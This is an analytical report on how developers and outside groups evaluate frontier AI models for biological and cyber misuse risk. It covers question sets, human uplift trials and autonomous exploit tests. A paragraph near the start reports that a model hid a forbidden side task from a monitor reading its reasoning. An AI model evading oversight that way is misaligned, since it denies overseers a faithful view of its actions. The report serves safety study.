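The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed more cyber tasks when they could process more text, which is direct evidence that effort matters. The results for Astra are less consistent. Removing refusals made little difference to the three tests of biological prediction, but the tacit-knowledge score changed by almost 27 points depending on how refusals were treated.

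The highest reasoning setting doesn't always produce the most worrying result. OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide a forbidden side task from software that monitored its written reasoning, and the model did this better at lower reasoning settings than at higher ones. The test concerned oversight of the model rather than human misuse, but it suggests that a tester who uses only the highest setting could miss worrying results.

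Mistakes in setting up a test can also distort its results. Nearly three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. On the protein test OpenAI is retiring, both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra scored 0 per cent, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to treat unexpected patterns as possible signs of a faulty assessment, though a generally stronger model may really be worse at a narrow task.

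Thorough elicitation takes time, and companies now release models more often. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and saves slower work, such as laboratory studies and testing by outside experts, for cases that seem to need it. The senior staff who review the results can accept them or ask for a deeper study. A weak automated test is most harmful when it produces a reassuring score, because the reviewers may then see no reason to look further.

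### Does the strongest test overstate the danger?

Most misusers can't do what a developer's testers can. The testers may have built the model, can switch off its refusals, and know which scaffolds work best. A person with a chat account and little spare time has none of these advantages. A developer that treats the testers' result as a forecast of what that person will manage may add restrictions that hinder legitimate researchers without preventing much harm.

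The Frontier Model Forum partly accepts this objection. It advises developers to match their effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Some weaknesses in a test, such as poor instructions or broken tools, are easy to fix, and a misuser would probably fix them too. Others are obstacles that only certain adversaries could overcome, and only some of the time. The Forum warns that treating both kinds alike could lead developers to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

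The main reply is that techniques improve and spread. A method that only a few specialists know when a model comes out may be available to everyone a few months later, often as ready-made software. The Forum says this often happens soon after a release. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly allowed for the possibility that somebody would steal the model, or modify it through Anthropic's own retraining service, in the months after testing. Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

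Misusers can also combine models, a risk that even a thorough test of a single model would miss. The Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas and another that is better at working out the details. An adversary could use both to get past an obstacle that neither could overcome alone.

The safety margin a model needs before release depends partly on whether its developer can act later. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again when a new technique appears, then tighten its safeguards. It can't tighten the safeguards on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so an open-weight model needs a larger margin.

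Better safeguards strengthen the original objection. The Forum justified helpful-only testing partly because people with few resources could get around refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra resists such attempts significantly better than its predecessor. If that holds up in use, the helpful-only result will overstate what a novice can obtain by a wider margin, though it will remain relevant to anyone who steals the model. A developer would then need the helpful-only result to decide how strong its safeguards should be, and separate tests of the released product to estimate what a novice could get.

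## How do evaluators test whether a model's answers help a misuser?

A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure, but the person asking still has to obtain the materials, carry out the steps and notice when something goes wrong. Evaluators who test a model as an adviser therefore want to know how good its advice is and how much uplift it provides, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Most published work of this kind concerns biology, where specialists have long assumed that a lack of practical skill stops most amateurs.

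Evaluators use question sets, specialists who probe the model, and controlled trials. Question sets compare a model's knowledge with that of human experts. Specialists working freely with a model can find abilities that nobody thought to write a question about. Only the trials measure uplift directly, but they take months, so developers run them less often.

### Question sets scored against experts

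OpenAI chose the four question sets for its High threshold in biology because it assumed that a novice's main obstacles are learning laboratory skills and working out why an experiment failed. One set is the 60 tacit-knowledge questions described earlier, and the other three are about troubleshooting.

Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote and reviewed the 322 questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely earns credit. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 per cent.

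OpenAI rewrote 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, and the model has to suggest a fix. TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that aren't available online. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, substantially altered any that came from publications, and wrote three questions about each.

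For all three sets, OpenAI's indicative threshold is roughly the score that only the best fifth of the experts exceeded.

| Test | Questions | Experts tested | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

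Astra's raw score on the virology test was two and a half times the experts' average. It fell short only on ProtocolQA, which is surprising because that test uses published procedures that the model could have seen in training. If Astra were mostly recalling text, it should have done worse on the private protocols. The thresholds are also less precise than they look. Only two or three of the 12 experts scored above the TroubleshootingBench threshold, so a different 12 might have set it noticeably higher or lower.

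When SecureBio tested Astra separately, the model scored 57.8 per cent on the virology test, excluding questions it refused. This was the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the earlier model, Sol, about 54 per cent in one configuration. But Astra did no better than Sol on SecureBio's human pathogens test (65.9 against 66.5 per cent) and did worse on the World Class Biology set (61.6 against 67.6 per cent).

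The next model, released in November, followed a similar pattern. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes it as highly capable, with "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". The models' progress in biology may have slowed, or the tests may have too few hard questions left to detect it.

OpenAI has been adding other kinds of question. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests that bear on its High and Critical thresholds from those that are only informational. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one new exploratory test, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the experiment will support a given hypothesis. Nobody can look up the answers, but 21 results are too few to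 detect small improvements between models.

The older sets remain in use. OpenAI wrote in September that it might retire TroubleshootingBench because models now score so highly on it, but the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which OpenAI published eight weeks later for a life-science research model, includes the test again.

A low score on these tests is easier to interpret than a high one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a model that does badly probably adds little risk, but that a good result is "highly ambiguous". It gives more weight to the virology test than to most others because the test is hard and concentrates on know-how that virologists pick up in the lab. But even in that test, an expert has written each question clearly and in the right technical terms, and a novice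 with a failed experiment may never ask such a question because they may not know which details matter.

### Probing by specialists

Developers also ask specialists to try to get dangerous information from a model, a practice they call expert red-teaming. The specialists choose their own questions and follow up on the answers. They can recognise subtle mistakes and poorly worded good ideas that an automatic marking scheme would miss.

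Anthropic used this method alongside two human trials to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the company's system card, more than a dozen experts took part, and their median rating for uplift was 2 on a scale that went up to 4. They regarded the model as a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time, but it did not consistently offer new insights. It also tended to suggest complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at identifying which plans would work.

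Such weaknesses have strongly influenced Anthropic's decisions about CB-2, the new-weapons threshold. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May 2026. The specialists' impressions have become harder to summarise as a yes or no. In June, Anthropic described its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

In a narrower exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a helpful-only version of the model and asked them to seek sensitive, non-public information about biological threats. Turner reports that they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary who lacked specialised knowledge and was looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

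This is useful evidence about what a beginner could get by asking vaguely. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns help for an expert, because an expert adversary would use all their knowledge to steer the conversation. There were only two testers, and readers can't check their verdict because OpenAI withheld the details, which could themselves be dangerous.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises usually end when harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it. Reports also rarely compare the model's answers with what the same person could have found by searching the web. Vaccaro and colleagues cite as an example an older Google exercise in which specialists judged whether Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions, but nobody measured what the answers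 allowed a person to do.

### Differences, ratios and small numbers

A trial measures how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. Researchers can express the result as a difference or a ratio.

Suppose that 1 of 100 novices completes a hard task using the internet alone, while 4 of another 100 complete it with a model. The difference is 3 percentage points and the ratio is 4. On an easier task, 40 of 100 succeed without the model and 60 of 100 with it, so the difference is 20 points and the ratio is only 1.5. The hard task's result sounds more alarming as a ratio, although the model helped only 3 more people succeed there and 20 more on the easier task. Those 3 people may still matter more if the hard task leads to a catastrophe and the easier one doesn't. Readers need the difference, the ratio and the success rate without the model.

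Ratios also become unreliable when hardly anyone succeeds. If each group had 50 people, and 4 succeeded with the model and 1 without it, the ratio would still be 4. But even if the model made no difference, chance alone would put at least 4 of the 5 successes in the model group about 18 per cent of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the standard measure, partly because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems. The ratio is infinite if somebody succeeds with the model and nobody succeeds without it. They treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has enabled something new and that the result deserves the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, however, it could easily be a false alarm, because if the true success rate without help is 2 per cent, a group of 50 will contain no successes about 36 per cent of the time.

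They recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether people are adding anything or only passing on its answers. They also want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. Researchers who find no significant difference should test whether the effect is small enough to dismiss, because a trial that is too small will usually miss a real effect.

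### The early trials

In one of the first well-known trials, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams role-played attackers planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time. But with 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and it tested models from the summer of 2023.

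OpenAI published its own human study in 2024. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that it, like RAND's, concerned written work. Participants in such studies look up information or write plans, but they don't have to make the plans work. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise several studies, including OpenAI's and others from Anthropic and Meta, for problems such as small samples and missing comparison groups.

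Trials were still rare and small the following year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of company safety practices, listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. In groups this small, one unusually able person can shift the average considerably.

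Mythos Preview's results in two later Anthropic trials were less dramatic than one might expect from its question scores. *RSP Evaluations* reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in the trial on virology protocols. *CB Threat Models*, from the same third-party site, reports that in the other trial, where participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario, no one wrote a plan that expert graders considered both greatly improved by the model's help and credible to carry out.

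Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, designed a larger planning study that covered all four CBRN domains. For the biological part, they recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with ordinary internet tools and another with a model. A third planned without the model on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts who didn't know which group had written each plan rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

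The experts sometimes rated model-assisted plans as highly as instruction from a specialist teacher, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. The two findings are compatible because a plan can be good without being much better than one a similar person would write using a search engine.

The revision part of the study is harder to interpret because no group spent a second day revising without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day. The comparison between people who started with the model and people who started without it doesn't have this problem.

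### A written trial with a large effect

In February 2026, two research teams published trials of novices using nearly the same generation of models, and their results look quite different.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. (This is a different Zhang from the one who surveyed threat actors.) The researchers, mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited 10 people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks, either with or without models throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those working with models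 could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. Those percentages fit an odds ratio of 4.16 rather than a fourfold rise in accuracy, and the paper labels the interval as an odds ratio.

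Odds are successes divided by failures. At 5 per cent accuracy the odds are 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18 per cent. So the novices became about three and a half times as accurate, a gain of roughly 12 or 13 percentage points. This is still a large effect, but even with the models the novices got most answers wrong.

On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, while experts averaged 22.2 per cent. On the human-pathogen test, novices' scores rose from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent with models, compared with 31.0 per cent for experts. Experts still did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5 per cent compared with 25.3 per cent for novices with models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues or AI models, so their scores don't represent the best a laboratory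 team could do.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the assisted novices' score. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or to accept them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic exam, on which assisted novices scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1.

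Only 10 people in the trial answered the written questions, so those results depend heavily on how typical these people were, however many answers they gave. Some participants already had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. A few found questions from two of the public tests online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests. Participants also knew whether they had a model, and may have tried harder or felt more confident when they did. None of this seems likely to account for a fivefold gap on the virology test, but it makes the overall figure less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

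### A laboratory trial with a small one

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, tested novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools for them, including the AI summaries on search pages.

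Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a benign virus as a stand-in. They had safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols or instruction in using the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which participants had used a model.

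The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the benign virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

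Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which means it can't support the claim that models gave no help.

The results for individual tasks and steps suggest that the models gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That count somewhat overstates how consistent the advantage was, since anyone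 who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the true effect was positive. The upper end is well below the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect, but the interval includes a doubling, so a developer worried about an effect of that size could not rule it out.

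The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, helped to fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main outcome measure before the trial began, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

### Why the two results differ

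Differences between the models can't explain much of the gap, because both teams used products from the same three companies in roughly the same months. The gap probably comes from the tasks and from how people used the models.

Time may be part of the explanation. A model that already knows the answer to an obscure question greatly helps somebody who has only a few hours, but somebody with eight weeks can eventually find the same information by searching. A result from Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. When they gave participants in both conditions the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, the advantage of having models disappeared, with participants scoring 53.4 per cent with models and 58.2 per cent without. The researchers suspect that handing out the paper caused this, although they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused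 to help.

Laboratory work also depends on a long series of steps, and advice may improve only some of them. If a project has ten steps and a novice gets each one right 75 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 5.6 per cent. A model that made success at one step certain would raise this to only 7.5 per cent, even though it would look extremely helpful on a written test about that step.

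Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, may also know too little to spot a wrong answer or ask a better question. In the assembly task, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the requests were correct only about as often as everyone else's, because the models often made mistakes about which DNA sequences and reagents to use.

Some participants may have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training on the models, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is often the easiest way to show what went wrong in an experiment. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice of the same kind would have helped. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without models increasingly believed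 that having one would have helped.

Each trial also differs from real misuse. The written tasks required no physical work. The laboratory trial simplified the DNA assembly and supplied the building, equipment and materials, which a misuser would have to obtain. But its participants were not allowed to do homework, had less time and probably less motivation than a determined misuser, and used models more than a year older than Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case for the most advanced models.

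Because trials are slow, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on question sets, and running further trials as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. The two 2026 results show that this would be difficult for laboratory work. A formula based on written trials would probably overestimate a model's effect in the laboratory, and there are very few laboratory trials to build a better one from.

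### Does tacit knowledge still hold amateurs back?

A disagreement about tacit knowledge, or hands-on know-how, underlies much of this research. If weapons development depends on such knowledge, a model that can only write and talk will be of limited use to a beginner. Zhang and colleagues count tacit knowledge and specialised expertise among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

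Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. From these they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that language models can put these elements into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and judged their guidance on producing live poliovirus to be accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

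Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Making explosives differs from working with viruses, and a single success reveals little about how many others tried and failed. Two authors who knew what to look for judged the model's guidance in the conversations to be accurate, but no novice then followed it in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues observed novices in a laboratory, and their results offer some support to each side. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers therefore expected it to be difficult, yet more than half of the people who had only the internet succeeded. Five of them completed all three central tasks without a teacher or a model. Lacking a mentor did not stop these people, much as Brent and McKelvey would predict.

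More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the central tasks, despite having a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. This supports the view that written advice is not enough for most beginners. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. Misusers can watch videos too, so they may have little trouble obtaining knowledge that is hard to put into words.

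A failure rate above 90 per cent would be reassuring if the threat were a criminal scheme that needs many competent people. It is less reassuring for a weapon that could cause a pandemic, because the few people who succeed matter most, and evaluators can learn little about them from a trial's average.

If, as Brent and McKelvey argue, determined amateurs can learn these skills from written instructions and videos, the danger is greater than biosecurity specialists assumed, but much of it exists without any model. Neither the Norwegian bomber nor the five successful novices in the internet group had one. A weaker tacit-knowledge barrier raises the total risk, but it raises the risk a model adds only if the model supplies instructions that people couldn't otherwise find, understand or correct when something goes wrong.

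The dispute bears directly on safeguards. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its decision to treat Astra as High in biology. If a large trial found that current models provide little benefit, the case for relaxing some restrictions on legitimate biologists would be stronger. If it found a substantial benefit, developers could rely much less on a misuser's lack of laboratory skill.

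## What changes when the AI system can act on its own?

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with access to models still had to carry out every step themselves, and most of them failed. An agent can carry out the steps for them when the work can be done on a computer. It can look for a weakness, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again while the person who set the goal does something else. The question for evaluators therefore changes from what a person would learn from a chatbot to what an agent would get done.

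The misuser still needs a goal, some money and access to the model. The agent can supply most of the skill and labour, and it keeps trying after failed attempts. A person with no training in computer security might therefore get a result that used to require a trained team, and the quality of that result would depend much more on the agent's skill than on the person's.

Retrying failed steps can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a project. Take again a project of ten steps that each succeed 75 per cent of the time, which a single pass completes about 5.6 per cent of the time. If an agent can recognise when a step has failed and can try each step up to three times in total, each step succeeds 98.4 per cent of the time and the whole project about 85 per cent. This assumes that the tries are independent and that failures do no harm. Both assumptions are nearly true of running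 programs on one's own computer, but a spoilt laboratory sample may set the work back by weeks, and a failed attempt on a guarded network may alert its defenders.

### Autonomy in OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for a novice, but a model can reach the Critical threshold by doing the whole job "without human intervention". In that case, the user's training hardly matters.

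In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level already covers automated operations against reasonably well-defended targets, so autonomy alone doesn't separate it from Critical. Critical also requires hardened targets, which have extra protections against attack. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) and turn them into working exploits, or attack programs, for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise a new strategy and carry out a whole attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

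Evaluators need different evidence for thresholds like these. They can test for High in biology by scoring a model's answers against those of experts, then inferring how much those answers would help a novice. For Critical in cybersecurity, they need to see an agent complete the task on a realistic system. They no longer need volunteers to work with the model, because the agent does the work itself. But to estimate marginal risk, they still have to compare the new agent with older agents and existing hacking tools.

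### What agent tests measure

Testers give the agent a piece of software or a simulated network, a goal, some tools and a budget, then leave it to work. They often hide a string of characters where only a successful intruder could read it. A program can then confirm success by checking the string, so nobody has to judge whether a written plan would have worked.

Tests that use known software flaws differ in what they count as success. ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges, gives no credit for partial progress, and a second AI agent checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 signs of progress towards full control of a program. Partial credit can give an earlier warning, because a model may be able to complete most of an attack long before it can complete a whole one.

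The number of attempts also matters. SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can figure out how a program works without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for the best of four, and the latter is closer to what a patient misuser could achieve. With four attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges, compared with 68.7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs were written privately for the test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

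Testers measure an agent's budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. On SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. A misuser would care about the cost of each success, which depends on the price of an attempt and how often attempts succeed. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten, a success costs $500 on average. A new model that succeeds half the time at the same price per attempt would lower that to $100. That drop can raise the risk even if the new model can't do anything the old one couldn't.

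The scaffold can affect the score as much as the model does. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, cites results from ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, not misuse. Astra scored 63 per cent, but 99 per cent with a new adapter connecting it to the test. An evaluator who had tested it only without the new adapter would have badly underestimated the model.

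Marking can go wrong too. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 flaws for agents to find in the parts of web browsers that run JavaScript, the programming language of most web pages. OpenAI found that the public marking program could not always identify which flaw an agent had triggered, which limited how high a model could score. OpenAI added a second agent to check the first agent's work. This may improve the marking, but it makes the result depend on another model's judgement.

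### Growth in the length of tasks

A score of 70 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. The UK AI Security Institute measures difficulty by estimating how long a cybersecurity expert would need for each task. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute expects Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if it can use 2.5 million tokens on each.

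In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months. Over a year, the time horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its starting length at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

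Other researchers have found similar rates. The institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software engineering, a broader skill. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested models on attack tasks with the help of ten security professionals, estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The best models Lyptus tested succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. The three-hour figure isn't comparable with the institute's, which is based on an 80 per cent success rate, because models can handle longer tasks when they are allowed to fail more often.

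The growth rate is less certain for the longest tasks. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The February doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, so the trend doesn't depend on any one model. The bigger problem is that the tests are now too easy for the newest models. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and without the token limit models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon, only tell that it is longer than its tasks can measure.

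According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models of early 2024 could complete only about a tenth of apprentice-level tasks. The tasks are self-contained, whereas an intruder has to string many together. The institute tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to get through. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on its shorter tasks, and thinks a larger budget would probably have improved the results.

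### The cyber assessment of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. By then OpenAI had retired both of its automated tests for High cyber ability because models were scoring at or near the maximum. Its new evidence came from a larger set of automated tests, long attempts on real software and an outside company's evaluation.

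ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the agent gets the vulnerable software, a short description and the official fix, but no example of a working attack. It has five attempts, and one complete success earns full marks. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this score, because Astra's training data could have included public material about these old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the program. Recalled flaws could still help a misuser attack out-of-date software. But the Critical threshold depends on exploiting flaws nobody has written about, and success by recall is poor evidence that a model can do that. ExploitBench also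 tests V8 without the further protections of the full browser.

OpenAI therefore built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cut-off. OpenAI reports that Astra took control much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days during the test, which it can't have recalled from published flaws, and used them in its attack. The results reflect the wider access that OpenAI plans to give vetted defenders, so ordinary customers should not expect to reproduce them.

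Both models have scores on four other tests. Sandbox Bench is a set of OpenAI challenges based on software like that in its internal systems. All but one of the flaws in the challenges were zero-days. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, ran two of the other tests: FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks.

| Test | Result reported | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
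|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Challenges solved within four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Targets broken | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Challenges solved | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Scenarios solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per solution across all its tests was about a third of Sol's.

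The evidence closest to the wording of the threshold came from OpenAI's security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra had OpenAI's standard coding software, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It found several zero-days in each target. In the browser test, it took 29 hours to produce an attack that gave it control outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours.

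These results are impressive, but OpenAI describes only one project per target, which isn't enough to estimate how often Astra would succeed. The experts also helped a little in the browser test by noticing that the first success didn't count, because protections were missing, and setting a new goal. A misuser might not have noticed the missing protections, but would soon have found that the attack didn't work on real browsers.

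Irregular's findings are more mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* states that the observed abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular still thought that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

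OpenAI's experts, on the other hand, broke two targets that the company describes as hardened. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". They also tested under different conditions, as OpenAI's agents had access to the public internet and Irregular's did not. Either explanation leaves some doubt about whether Astra meets the first Critical condition, which requires exploits against "many" hardened critical systems. The browser and operating system that OpenAI tested run on many computers, but they are only two pieces of software. OpenAI had to decide whether breaking them, together with the results on less protected targets, was enough. It chose the stricter rating, which is easier to defend because any round of testing shows only the minimum a model can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI has since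 given the same cyber rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Biology tests for agents

Astra made no comparable jump in biology. OpenAI has four current tests for its Critical threshold, all of which require a model to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Three use unpublished data. Astra did not reach the indicative threshold on any of them. It came closest on a test of protein prediction, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost exactly Sol's score. On two others, its best scores were about two-thirds and three-fifths of the threshold. The fourth measures error, so lower scores are better, and Astra's best result was 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40.

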